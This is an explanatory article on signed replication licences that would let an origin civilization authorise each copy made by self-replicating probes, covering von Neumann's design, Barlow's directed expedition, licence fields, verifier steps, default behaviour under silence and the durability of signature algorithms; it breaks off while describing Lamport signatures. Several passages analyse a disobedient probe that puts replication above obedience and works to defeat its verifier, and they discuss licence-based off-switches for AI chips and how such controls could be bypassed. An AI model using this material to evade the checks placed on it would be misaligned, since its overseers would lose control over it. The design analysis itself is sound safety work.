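# Cryptographically signed replication licences for self-replicating probes

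## What a signed replication licence is and where the idea comes from

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft, or a group of machines, that builds working copies of itself from material at its destination. Many writers call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the logic of self-copying machines in the 1940s. A replication licence is a signed message that permits a named probe to make a stated number of copies under stated conditions. The origin, the civilization that launched the first probes, signs the message with a secret key. Each probe carries a verifier, the hardware and software that check a licence, and starts building only if the check succeeds.

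The idea combines two bodies of work that have had little contact. Astronomers and physicists have argued since about 1980 over whether any sensible civilization would launch self-replicating machines. Since the 1970s, cryptographers have developed ways to verify who sent a message, even when the sender is far away or long dead.

### How a machine copies itself

*The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (von Neumann, 1948) showed how a machine could build others no simpler than itself, as living things do. This seems impossible at first, because a machine must contain a complete description of the machine it builds, plus the equipment to carry that description out, which suggests that each generation should be simpler than the last.

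His design has a constructor, a copier, a controller and a stored description. The constructor reads a description of a machine and builds that machine from a supply of elementary parts. The copier duplicates any description it receives, without acting on the contents. The controller has the constructor build the new machine, then has the copier duplicate the description, places the duplicate inside the new machine and releases it. If the description is of the constructor, copier and controller themselves, the result is a second self-copying machine, which can make a third in the same way.

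Von Neumann's design works because the constructor follows the machine's description as instructions, while the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. The description therefore doesn't have to contain a picture of itself, which would need to contain another picture, and so on without end. Von Neumann compared the description's role to that of a gene. In a probe, the stored description is the blueprint. The controller is the natural place for a licence check, since the constructor builds nothing until the controller starts it.

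Whether anyone could build a physical self-replicating probe was still in dispute in 2026. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, doubted that a probe could make its own furnace linings, wire insulation and semiconductors from asteroid rock. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, had pointed to 3D-printed motors as a sign that the technology is coming.

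### Why copying worries people

The physicist Frank Tipler saw self-replication as a cheap way to explore the galaxy. In a passage included in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), he wrote that a civilization would need to pay for only a few probes, and their descendants would reach the other stars "with no further expense to the original species". He thought they could fill the galaxy in 300 million years. Ellery calculated that if each probe produced two offspring per generation, 24 generations would yield about 424 billion probes, enough for roughly four per star in a galaxy of 100 billion stars.

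The low cost and the danger both arise because, once the first probes have left, further copies need neither the origin's money nor its consent. In a 1972 lecture quoted at length in Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), the physicist Freeman Dyson warned that self-reproducing machines could offer "a rapid road to ecological disaster" if people used them unwisely. Dyson assumed that their programs would always remain under human control, but the quoted passage gives no method for ensuring this.

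In a letter printed in Physics Today's *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982), the physicist and science fiction writer Gregory Benford argued that cosmic rays would alter the instructions of self-replicating probes and that no template could guarantee a faithful copy. He warned that altered probes might compete with their makers for raw materials, or even return home to attack them. He expected a wise society to exert some control over its probes by keeping them within a few hundred parsecs of home (a parsec is about 3.3 light-years).

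In 1983, Carl Sagan and William Newman went further and argued that no prudent civilization would build such probes at all, because a mutated line might wipe out the homeworld or convert the galaxy's matter into more probes, according to Wiley's summary in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011). They disagreed with Tipler partly because they assumed much faster replication than he did, according to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012). Slower replication would give the makers more time to react, but growth would still be exponential while materials lasted.

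Tipler had answered this danger before their paper appeared. Wiley points out that Tipler, in the 1980 article they were responding to, conceded that probes might mutate but argued that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead. Engineers could build in restrictions so basic that any altered copy would fail from the start. Wiley thought a simple checksum, a short number that reveals errors in copied data, might be enough. He also compared the probes with the human body, whose cells divide about 10,000 trillion times in a lifetime. Exploring the galaxy would take only about 100 billion replications, so he reckoned the risk of a "cancer" among the probes would be about 1/100,000 of one person's lifetime risk.

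That comparison is weaker than it looks because it assumes that a probe would copy itself as reliably as a human cell and have equally good defences against runaway growth, which is much of what Sagan and Newman doubted. A tumour also normally dies with its host, while a runaway line of probes would stop only when it ran out of material.

Ellery's position is closer to Tipler's. He thinks the probes are too useful for fear to deter everyone, and he proposes using error-correcting codes and redundant copies of the program to cap the number of replications, much as many human cells stop dividing after a set number of divisions. This would guard against accidents, but the builders must choose the cap before launch. They cannot later raise it for a probe that reaches an empty planetary system, or lower it for one that finds inhabitants. With a licence, whoever holds the signing key makes the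 decision once the probe is ready to copy itself.

### Keys, hashes and signatures

The simplest form of authorization would be a password shared by the origin and all its probes, but anyone who took a probe apart could read the password and start issuing permissions. Public-key cryptography instead uses a pair of mathematically related keys: a secret key, which the signer guards, and a public key, which can be shared with anyone and stored in every probe. A digital signature is a value that the signer computes from a message with the secret key, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Someone who captured a probe could therefore use its public key to check licences, but could not issue them.

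Signers normally begin by applying a hash function, which reduces a message of any length to a short, fixed-length value. Cryptographers believe the function is infeasible to invert. It should also be infeasible to find two messages with the same hash.

The example uses RSA, a signature method from the 1970s, with unrealistically small numbers. The origin picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with the exponent 3. Its secret exponent is 7, which works because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. The licence reads "probe 12 may make 3 copies". A toy hash multiplies the probe number by ten, adds the number of copies and keeps the remainder when the result is divided by 33. Here, 10 × 12 + 3 = 123, which leaves a remainder of 24.

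| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The origin signs | 24⁷, remainder on division by 33 | The signature is 18 |
| The probe checks the signature | 18³ = 5,832, remainder on division by 33 | 24 |
| The probe hashes the licence | 123, remainder on division by 33 | 24, a match, so the probe accepts |
| A forger changes 3 copies to 9 | 129, remainder on division by 33 | 30, no match, so the probe refuses |

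The key and the hash in this toy scheme are both easy to break. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the secret exponent, so real RSA keys use products hundreds of digits long. The hash of "Probe 12 may make 36 copies" is also 24, so the origin's signature on a licence for 3 copies is equally valid on a licence for 36.

Cryptographers define unforgeability, the security they want from a signature scheme, through an imagined contest. A forger receives the public key and may ask the signer to sign any messages, choosing each one after seeing the earlier signatures. The forger wins by producing a valid signature on any message the signer never signed, even a useless one. The scheme is unforgeable if no forger with a realistic amount of computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning.

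This strict definition suits probes because an adversary who intercepted transmissions or salvaged old machines might collect thousands of genuine licences to study. But it doesn't cover theft of the secret key or reuse of a genuine licence, since neither involves forgery. For RSA and similar schemes, unforgeability also depends on the assumption that certain mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, are hard to solve.

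### From nanotechnology to probes

The closest ancestors of the replication licence come from debates about nanotechnology around 2000. The worry was about assemblers, hypothetical devices that would build products molecule by molecule and might also build more assemblers. In February 1999 the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing held a workshop on safety in Monterey, California. The participants included K. Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* had made assemblers famous. After further revision, the Foresight Institute published the results in 2000 as the *Foresight Guidelines*.

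Several of the recommendations resemble parts of a licensing scheme. One is that any device holding a full description of its own manufacture should encrypt it so that a replication error would randomize the blueprint. With a suitable cipher, one wrong digit in the encrypted text turns the decrypted text into gibberish, leaving the damaged copy with nothing usable to build from. Designers should also consider making replication depend on broadcast transmissions and programming termination dates into devices. Replicating systems should leave audit trails so that people could trace what had copied what.

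This kind of encryption is a different safeguard from a signature. A device must decrypt its blueprint to use it, so it must carry the key or receive it from outside. Successful decryption is not evidence that anyone approved this particular copy. Dependence on broadcasts is closer to a licence, because it lets someone outside the device withhold permission. But the Guidelines do not mention signatures or specify how a device would tell a genuine broadcast from a fake one.

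Dyson told Freitas and Merkle's readers that using encryption "as a safeguard against hijacking" was the idea he found most interesting. In May 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a nanotechnology bill that listed self-replicating machines and encryption among the subjects for a safety study. Freitas and Merkle record that the final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible.

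Signatures came up separately on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in future technology. In February 2000 the science fiction writer Charlie Stross raised the possibility of hiding code in assemblers that would recognize dangerous designs and build something else instead. The programmer Hal Finney (2000) objected in *Re: NANO: Hacking assembler security* that hidden code depends on secrecy and breaks easily when the software changes. He thought home assemblers would more likely offer a catalogue of designs, with limits that users could not remove.

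The next morning Yudkowsky (2000), in the same thread, supplied a mechanism. If the nanotechnology company Zyvex wanted to sell more than one "Anything Box", Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested, it would program the boxes to build only objects signed with its RSA key, and it would not sign designs for submachine guns or for more boxes. (He wrote "public" key, but signing requires the secret one.)

Two hours later, Finney proposed that a large share of humanity should do the signing. He described threshold signatures, in which a large enough subset of a group must cooperate to sign, and recalled suggesting "years ago" that the boxes should build only what, say, 80% of the human race had approved. He called this "the ultimate democracy". The world population was then about 6.1 billion, so a single approval would have needed some 4.9 billion participants. Stross (2000) replied the following day that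 he liked the idea but considered the choice of approvers as much a political problem as a cryptographic one. He also warned that an irresponsible government might hijack the top of any such hierarchy.

These proposals differ from a replication licence in what the signature covers. In Yudkowsky's and Finney's proposals, people sign a design, and a box could then presumably build that design any number of times. A replication licence has to name the probe and limit the number of copies. Yudkowsky's boxes would also never build other boxes, whereas a probe is meant to build other probes, so each one must pass a working verifier and the correct public key to the probes it builds.

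No complete design for signed licences on interstellar probes is known to have been published. The closest proposal in the space exploration literature is Martin Barlow's scheme for directed probes. The rest has to come from the nanotechnology proposals and from cryptographic practice on Earth, which usually relies on messages arriving quickly and on someone being able to replace a broken machine.

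### What a signature proves

A valid signature is evidence that someone with the secret key approved a particular message. It affects a machine only if the builders made the machine's operation depend on the result of checking the signature. Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes?* gives Tipler's definition of the payload as a constructor "capable of making any device" from the right materials and program. Such a constructor could also make a probe that doesn't check signatures.

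Von Neumann's analysis suggests how a probe might lose its verifier by accident. He considered a self-copying machine whose description also covers an additional device, and noted that a mutation in the additional part would alter the machine's by-product without stopping it from reproducing. If engineers simply added a verifier to a finished probe, a fault could similarly disable the verifier while leaving the copying machinery intact, and the probe's descendants would inherit the fault. To prevent this, the engineers would have to design the controller so that it cannot start the constructor without the verifier's approval.

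## Writing the licence and the check that enforces it

### What the scheme must withstand

A licensing scheme has to cope with accidents, stolen keys and disobedient probes. In an accident, such as the cosmic-ray damage that Benford feared, nobody is trying to defeat the check, so the designers only need to make a random fault very unlikely to get past it. A thief with a stolen signing key is harder to stop, because the thief's signatures would be valid. The hardest case is a probe whose software prioritises replication over obedience, whether through damage, tampering or a mistake in how its makers specified its goals. Such a probe contains the verifier, the blueprint and the constructor, and it may have centuries to work on them.

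The closest working model for a licence comes from software updates. *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates* (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, 2022) describes what a signed update notice for a small networked device should contain, and matches each item to the threats it counters. It leaves out attackers with physical access to the device, and warns that few defences remain once someone has compromised the trusted signer. Writing about molecular machines in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) similarly thought that layers of built-in controls could make replicators very safe in responsible hands, but that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most of them.

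### Barlow's directed expedition

In *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, Barlow (2012) proposed an expedition that Earth would keep directing after launch. Its probes travel at 1% of the speed of light. The first go to 10 to 100 of the nearest stars, all within about 20 light-years, and arrive 400 to 2,000 years after the mission starts. Each carries exploring robots and a slow assembler, which turns local material into components for a large factory. The factory makes the robots and assemblers for new probes. Barlow allows 1,000 years between a probe's arrival and the departure of its offspring.

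Each of these first colonies, which have no human inhabitants, would send out 1,000 to 10,000 probes to stars up to 100 light-years away. A 100-light-year hop takes 10,000 years of flight and 1,000 years of building, so the outer edge of the region the probes have reached advances 100 light-years every 11,000 years, or 10/11 of the probes' speed. At this rate they would explore the galaxy in about 10 million years.

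Each colony reports to and takes instructions from the colony that launched it, so orders pass down a chain from Earth. Some colonies, which Barlow calls end nodes, build a factory and explore their system but send out no probes. A probe that finds complex life reports home and waits for instructions, either before or after building its factory. Later in the mission, most stars would receive reduced probes that have no assembler and cannot reproduce. Barlow estimates that this would cut the number of full replications by a factor of about 1,000, which would reduce the number of licences needed by the same factor. He also suggests software limits on how many probes a factory can make and how many generations can follow. He does not specify how a colony would tell a genuine instruction from a forged one, a gap that a signed licence would fill.

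### The fields of a licence

Suppose that probe 17 goes to Tau Ceti, a Sun-like star about 12 light-years from Earth. At Barlow's speed it arrives in year 1200 of the mission. It surveys the system for 50 years and finds no life. In year 1250 it asks Earth for permission to build a factory and send two probes to Beta Hydri, a star about 24 light-years from Earth. (Barlow recommends one probe per star plus a margin for accidents.) Earth could reply with this licence:

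| Field | Entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | Probe 17 | Any probe that picks up the signal can use the licence |
| Target star | Beta Hydri | The parent can send its copies anywhere, including to an inhabited system |
| Number of copies | 2 | One licence permits endless copying |
| Blueprint hash | A 256-bit number computed from the whole blueprint | The parent can build an altered design with a genuine licence |
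| Serial number | 4 | The parent can use the licence again after building both copies |
| Expiry | Construction must start by year 1350 | The licence stays usable even if later discoveries make it unwise |
| Issuer | Earth, licensing key 2 | The verifier cannot tell which public key to use, or what limits apply to it |
| Signature | A value computed from all the other fields | Anyone can write a licence |

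The signature covers a hash of the software, so a short signature can protect an enormous file. Moran and colleagues use the same arrangement. They recommend hashing all of a fixed-size store, including empty space, because an attacker could otherwise add code after the end of a genuine file. In a probe, the hash also has to cover the verifier and public keys that go into each copy. Otherwise a parent could use a genuine licence to build copies with no verifier.

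The licence rations the number of copies a probe may make. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a similar licence for AI chips, which would unlock a set amount of computation and then expire. A probe must not pass its allowance on to its offspring. If every descendant could make two more copies on the same licence, a licence for two copies would permit unlimited growth. Each copy therefore has to leave with an allowance of zero and obtain its own licence. A licence for zero copies would let an end node build its factory without sending out any probes.

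The verifier at Tau Ceti cannot steer the copies once they have left, but it can write the target into each copy's permanent memory beforehand. When a copy arrives, its own verifier can compare that entry with the positions of the surrounding stars and reject every licence if the probe is in the wrong place.

The expiry date in this licence limits when construction may start but sets no deadline for finishing, since the work could take most of 1,000 years. Enforcing any expiry date requires a reliable clock. Moran and colleagues call for one that never runs backwards, even when the device loses power or receives new software, and point out that a device with a flawed clock may accept an old message as new. If probe 17's clock had stopped for 200 years during the flight, its verifier would keep accepting this licence until year 1550.

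The signature has to cover every other field, because anyone who relays the message can change a field that the signature leaves out. Moran and colleagues also forbid devices from basing any decision on the message's free text, which is only for human readers. The verifier should therefore ignore a note from someone at the origin saying that extra copies would be acceptable in an emergency.

### From receipt to construction

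Probe 17's request reaches Earth in year 1262. If the origin takes ten years to decide, it signs the licence in 1272 and the probe receives it in 1284. That leaves 66 years before the licence expires, enough for two more round trips of 24 years if the first reply arrives garbled. The 34 years between request and reply add about 3% to Barlow's 1,000-year cycle. The verifier then works through these steps:

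1. It copies the message into protected memory that no other part of the probe can alter.
2. It reads the format and length, and rejects any layout it doesn't recognize.
3. It finds the issuer's public key in its own permanent memory and checks the signature against the whole licence.
4. It compares the parent's number with the number built into its own hardware, and confirms from the stars that the probe is at Tau Ceti.
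5. It checks that serial number 4 is higher than any it has already accepted, that the licence has not expired, and that it holds no revocation (a signed order to stop accepting a key or licence).
6. It hashes the whole stored blueprint and compares the result with the hash in the licence.
7. It records serial number 4 as used, then sets the copy counter to 2.
8. It signals the controller to start the constructor.

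If any step fails or gives an unclear result, the verifier refuses. Engineers call this failing closed.

The protected memory in step 1 closes a gap that Moran and colleagues describe between checking a message and using it. Without it, an attacker could change the number of copies from two to 2,000 after the verifier had approved the licence but before the constructor read it. In step 7, the verifier records the serial number before it sets the counter, so if the power fails between the two, the probe loses a licence and has to ask for another. In the reverse order, the same failure could leave the probe with two copies to make and a licence it could use again.

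The factory may take centuries to build, and the blueprint could change in that time. The verifier should therefore hash the blueprint again before each copy, and subtract one from the counter before construction begins. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a similar counter for AI chips. It starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, rises when a valid licence arrives, falls with each permitted operation and blocks the chip when it reaches zero. Resetting to zero makes sense for a chip whose owner can soon get another licence, but a probe at Tau Ceti would wait 24 years for one after each power failure, so its counter needs to keep its value when the power fails.

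### A permission or a missing part

The steps above end with a signal to the controller. If the probe already holds a complete, readable blueprint, that signal only authorises construction, and anything that bypasses the verifier can start construction without it.

Petrie tries to make the licence check impractical to bypass by repeating it in thousands of places on a chip. Each "security block" checks licences independently and also performs an operation the chip needs, such as routing data. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without disrupting the chip operations they perform. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip with 80 billion. Szabo's *Proplets* (2001) called this general approach entanglement. In his scheme, small devices follow instructions signed by their owner, and the machinery they control cannot run without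 something they supply, such as the timing signals for an engine.

Designers could likewise distribute a probe's checks among the controllers for its furnaces, tools and assembler. This would be a good defence against a random fault, or against a thief who had captured a probe but lacked the tools to rebuild it. It would be weaker against the probe itself, because Petrie's design relies partly on most chip-editing tools being too coarse for the features of advanced chips, and a probe that makes its own chips can make different ones.

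Alternatively, the probe can lack something it needs, which the licence then supplies. The purest version is the broadcast architecture, which Freitas and Merkle adopted for their proposed molecular assembler. One central computer holds the plans and transmits simple instructions to many constructors, which follow them as they arrive and never store the whole design. Freitas and Merkle compare this with a living cell, where the nucleus sends out chemical messages and up to ten million ribosomes follow them to make proteins. They say that the part that copies itself is smaller and simpler, that operators can quickly redirect it to build something new, and that it is "inherently safe" because a constructor cannot work alone. Jacobstein's definition of an autonomous replicator supports the last point, since it requires a machine to have both the equipment to build a copy and the instructions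 for doing so.

Freitas and Merkle thought the system was most clearly safe when the central computer was large and under direct human control. For a probe at Tau Ceti, that computer would have to either stay on Earth or travel with the probe. If it travels with the probe, the constructors are harmless on their own, but the expedition as a whole is still an autonomous replicator. The forum post *Keeping self-replicating nanobots in check* has the same difficulty. It proposed that small replicators download their instructions from a "master" machine and never copy them, with each master getting its own instructions from a higher level. A commenter objected that this only moved the worry to runaway or mutated masters. The original poster replied that the masters would be fewer, larger and easier to control, but conceded that checksums and error correction would probably be enough. They may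 be enough to prevent accidents, but a checksum won't stop a probe that can calculate a new one.

If the computer stays on Earth, the difficulty is the amount of data to send. For example, a blueprint of 10¹⁵ bits (about 125 terabytes) would take about 32,000 years to send over a radio link carrying 1,000 bits per second. Barlow was also concerned that radio might be too slow for system updates, and imagined small data-carrying probes travelling at 10% of the speed of light. Loading the encrypted blueprint before launch and putting the decryption key in the licence would be far quicker. A 256-bit key would take about a quarter of a second to send over the same link.

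But a decryption key, unlike a public key or a signature, has to stay secret. If Earth broadcast probe 17's decryption key unencrypted, anyone listening near the signal's path could record it. Earth would have to encrypt the key so that only probe 17 could read it. Probe 17 would then have to carry its own secret, which someone who captured the probe might extract. Giving every probe a different secret and a differently encrypted blueprint would limit the damage to one machine. The probe might also keep the decrypted blueprint after its first licence. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* describes replication codes that change with each generation, but acknowledges that an altered design might not destroy the old codes.

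Alkabani and Koushanfar's *Active Hardware Metering for Intellectual Property Protection and Security* describes a way to stop chip manufacturers from making and selling extra working copies, even when they have the full design. Tiny variations in manufacturing cause each chip to power up in its own locked state. The manufacturer reads out that state and sends it to the designer, who knows the map of states and can work out which inputs will unlock that particular chip. A probe built on this principle could finish a copy but could not activate it until the origin had replied with that copy's code. The origin would therefore approve each machine individually after it was built, and each exchange would take 24 years. The method assumes that the builder cannot reconstruct the map from the design it holds, which is doubtful for a probe with centuries to try.

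A missing key could also come from the probe's surroundings. Riordan and Schneier's *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents* proposes a scheme in which travelling software searches its environment for a particular piece of data and turns it into a key. Call the data N and the hash function H. The program carries only H(H(N)), the result of hashing N twice. It hashes each observation twice, and when the result matches, it uses H(N) as the key. Someone who examined the program beforehand would find the double hash but could not work backwards to the key. For a probe, N might be the rounded orbital periods of the target star's planets, so that the blueprint would decrypt only in the right system. Small measurement errors would produce the wrong key, but the paper also describes a version that needs only some of the expected observations to match.

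Riordan and Schneier point out that an attacker who has both the program and the right environment has all the secrets. A disobedient probe at its target star has both. An attacker could also guess the key. Barlow counts about 15,000 stars within 100 light-years, and an attacker with good data on their planets could try them all almost instantly. Keys derived from the surroundings can therefore stop a lost probe from copying itself in the wrong place, but they cannot show that the origin consents. Riordan and Schneier allow for combining keys, so unlocking a blueprint could require both the planetary data and a secret from the licence.

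Time can be used in the same way. In one of their schemes, a server publishes a public key for each future date and releases the matching secret key only when that date arrives. A blueprint encrypted for year 1280 would be unreadable until then. A second scheme would block access after year 1350 by having the server refuse later requests for the key, so the probe would have to contact the server each time it needed the key. Together, the two schemes would let the probe decrypt the blueprint only during a set period.

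Withholding a key is the better protection against accidents, because a fault that disables the verifier still leaves the blueprint unreadable. It can also help against theft if the origin stores the decryption keys apart from the signing keys, since a thief would then need both. Against a disobedient probe, it works only until the probe receives its first key or invents the missing part itself. This lends some support to Barlow's remark that it might be desirable to limit the probes' intelligence, which he thought need not reach human level. However, losing the decryption keys would end replication permanently, even if every signing key survived. A careful origin would probably use a signature to show that the licence is genuine and put an encrypted key inside it so that the probe needs the licence to read the blueprint.

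### What silence should mean

Barlow considered what the probes should do if humanity died out or lost interest. The simplest options he saw were to continue anyway or to stop exploring, and he chose to stop "for simplicity". Every 100 years, the first colonies would ask Earth whether to continue. If 1,000 years passed without a positive answer, they would mothball the project and tell the colonies down the chain to build no more probes.

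The 1,000-year limit is as long as Barlow's whole replication cycle. If Earth stopped transmitting just after probe 17 received its licence in year 1284, the probe could finish its factory and launch both copies at about the time the limit ran out. The rule might therefore not stop probe 17 from replicating, though it would stop its copies from doing so.

Under Barlow's rule, only the first colonies stop when they hear nothing. Every colony beyond them continues until it receives an order to stop. This works well if the chain is intact. Suppose Earth falls silent when the frontier is 10,000 light-years away. The first colonies wait 1,000 years, and their order takes roughly another 10,000 years to catch up with the frontier. Meanwhile, the frontier advances only about 100 light-years, or one full hop. But if a relay has failed, the colonies beyond it never receive the order and keep building.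 Petrie requires regular renewal for a similar reason, since there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown location. Requiring a licence for each replication would make every probe stop by default, wherever the chain broke.

Whether stopping is the right default depends on why the origin is silent, which a probe may be unable to find out. The case for continuing is strongest if the origin is extinct and wanted the exploration finished. The probes might be its only legacy, and their discoveries could still be useful to someone else. But nobody would be left to correct a fault or decide what to do about an inhabited planet. If the origin has merely lost interest, stopping respects that it has not approved more copies, and a later generation could restart the work by sending new licences, provided the probes still functioned.

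The best reason for a probe to stop replicating when it hears nothing from Earth is that signals can be jammed. If silence meant permission, someone who wanted more probes could block the signals from Earth, without stealing or breaking any key. When probes treat silence as an order to stop, jamming can delay or even end the expedition, but it cannot cause replication, and Earth has time to respond. Petrie suggests backup channels for chips that lose contact, including physically transporting storage devices. One of Barlow's data-carrying probes could bring a licence to Tau Ceti in 120 years, well within the 1,000-year limit.

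The usual advice for household devices is the opposite. Moran and colleagues say that when a company stops issuing updates, the last valid software should have no expiry date, because otherwise the owner's device could stop working. A probe can follow this advice for everything except replication, so it can keep exploring, repairing itself and listening for Earth after its authority to make copies lapses.

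A probe that is never allowed to copy itself will eventually wear out without a replacement. The origin could prepare for a long silence by signing a limited series of reserve licences, each valid only after 1,000 years without contact and only for a single replacement. If every old probe shut down once its replacement was working, the number of probes would not grow. A jammer who blocked contact for long enough could trigger these replacements, but would add to the number of probes only if an old one failed to shut down.

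## Choosing a signature algorithm that can last

Probe 17 receives its licence in year 1284 and checks it with an algorithm that its makers chose before launch. Public-key cryptography dates from the 1970s, so in 2026 no signature algorithm had existed for even a twentieth of that time. If someone discovers a fast way to forge signatures while the probe is in flight, its verifier will accept the forgeries, and nobody will be close enough to replace the verifier.

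### Why every signature rests on an unproved assumption

Anyone with the public key can check a signature, so a forger can test guesses. A common elliptic-curve signature is 512 bits long, so a forger with unlimited computing power could write any licence, try all 2⁵¹² possible signatures and keep one that passes. Longer signatures only lengthen the search. Authentication codes that use a fresh shared secret for each message can resist even unlimited computation, because the forger has no way to test a guess. But anyone who captured the probe could read the secrets and forge licences with them.

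A signature is therefore secure only if forging it takes too long, which depends on whether one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. In a secure signature scheme, the step that turns random numbers into a key pair must be one-way, because anyone who could reverse it could work out the secret key from the public one. In 1990, John Rompel completed the proof of the converse, that any one-way function is enough to build a secure signature scheme. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that computers can quickly check answers to some problems but cannot quickly find them.

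In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disproved a related assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, by finding faster algorithms for 3SAT. In this puzzle, the solver looks for true-or-false values of n variables that satisfy a list of short conditions. The hypothesis was that solving time must grow exponentially with n. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) give the new running time in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* as 2 raised to a power of roughly n × log log n / √(log n), which is only slightly better than exponential. They think a weaker hypothesis from 1990 remains plausible, which is that no algorithm can reduce the exponent to n raised to a fixed power below 1, such as n^0.99.

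This result gives a forger little help. If the logarithms are base 2 and there is no hidden constant, the new exponent falls below n only when n exceeds 65,536. Writing the standard hash function SHA-256 as a 3SAT problem takes tens of thousands of variables or more, so inverting it with the new algorithms would take far longer than trying all 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit inputs.

Rumours of larger breakthroughs were circulating by late 2026. On 28 November, America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) found no verified proof that P = NP and no published fast method of factoring. Four days later, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but that it was unclear which research they meant. An origin choosing an algorithm therefore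 has to allow for unpublished attacks.

### RSA, elliptic curves and quantum computers

RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring. Elliptic-curve signatures depend on a similar problem. It is easy to add a point on a curve to itself a secret number of times, but hard to work out that number from the result. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that solves both problems quickly.

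The toy RSA key, 33, is large enough to show how the attack works. Dividing successive powers of 5 by 33 leaves the remainders 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20 and 1, and then the sequence repeats. The cycle has ten steps, and the remainder halfway through it is 23. The number just below 23 is 22, which shares the factor 11 with 33, and the number just above is 24, which shares the factor 3, so the secret primes are 11 and 3. Some starting numbers fail, in which case the attacker tries another. With a real key the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to step through, but a quantum computer could find its length without doing so.

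In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that a quantum computer with 20 million imperfect quantum bits could factor a 2,048-bit RSA key in eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to fewer than a million quantum bits working for less than a week. He assumed the same quality of hardware, so the reduction in quantum bits came from better methods.

Factoring on ordinary computers is also advancing, though more slowly. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher factored an 896-bit challenge number using an AI model and idle processors, but that 2,048-bit keys were still infeasible to break without a quantum computer.

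Moody, Perlner and colleagues' *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2026) sets out how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose standards much of the world follows, plans to retire these methods. Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026) explains that NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports that NIST will disallow them after 2035, with an earlier federal milestone of 2031 for signatures. An origin that relied on RSA alone would depend on nobody building a large quantum computer for more than a thousand years.

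### Lattice signatures

A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Roughly speaking, the public key describes the grid using long, nearly parallel steps, and the secret key is a set of unusually short steps that are hard to find from that description. No known quantum method finds such short steps quickly in general lattices.

NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, ML-DSA, uses lattices with a repeating algebraic pattern. Because of this pattern, 256 numbers can represent a 256 × 256 block, which makes keys smaller and calculations faster. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by outside cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), gives the algorithm's running time as n^(poly(k) × log n), where n is the size of each block, k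 is a measure of how many blocks there are, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k.

If k is fixed and the constants are left out, n^(log n) grows from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹ when n doubles from 256 to 512. An attack that took 2ⁿ steps would grow from 2²⁵⁶ steps to 2⁵¹². Larger blocks therefore add much less security against a quantum computer than cryptographers had believed.

The algorithm does not break ML-DSA. CIRG estimates that using it to attack even the smallest version would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, many more than older attacks need. ML-DSA reaches its higher security levels by using more blocks of the same size, and the number of operations the algorithm needs rises steeply with the number of blocks. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised organizations already using the standards to do nothing for now. After assessing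 the results, NIST (2026) said it was still confident in its standards.

A probe's makers, however, also need the algorithm to remain safe in the future. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but it is unclear whether the improvements will reach practical key sizes. In an update quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), Aaronson thought the effect might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the resources needed to add blocks.

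HAWK, another lattice scheme, was a candidate in NIST's search for additional signatures until its designers withdrew it after Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described an attack that halved its effective key size. For the smallest test version, the attack reduced the work of recovering a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reported that HAWK had survived two years of expert review before an AI model found the weakness in about 60 hours.

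The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked NIST's supporters why they did not accept larger keys in exchange for less structure. He wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that he never got an answer that fully made sense to him. On Earth the answer is partly speed, since a web server may set up thousands of connections a second. A probe that checks one licence in a thousand years has almost no use for that speed, so its makers can choose a larger, slower signature that depends on less structure.

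### Lamport's one-time signature

Hash-based signatures depend only on a hash function, which every other practical scheme needs as well. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport published the simplest one in 1979. With a 256-bit hash it works like this:

1. The origin picks 512 random numbers of 256 bits each and arranges them in 256 pairs. These are the secret key.
2. It hashes every number and publishes the 512 results, in order, as the public key.
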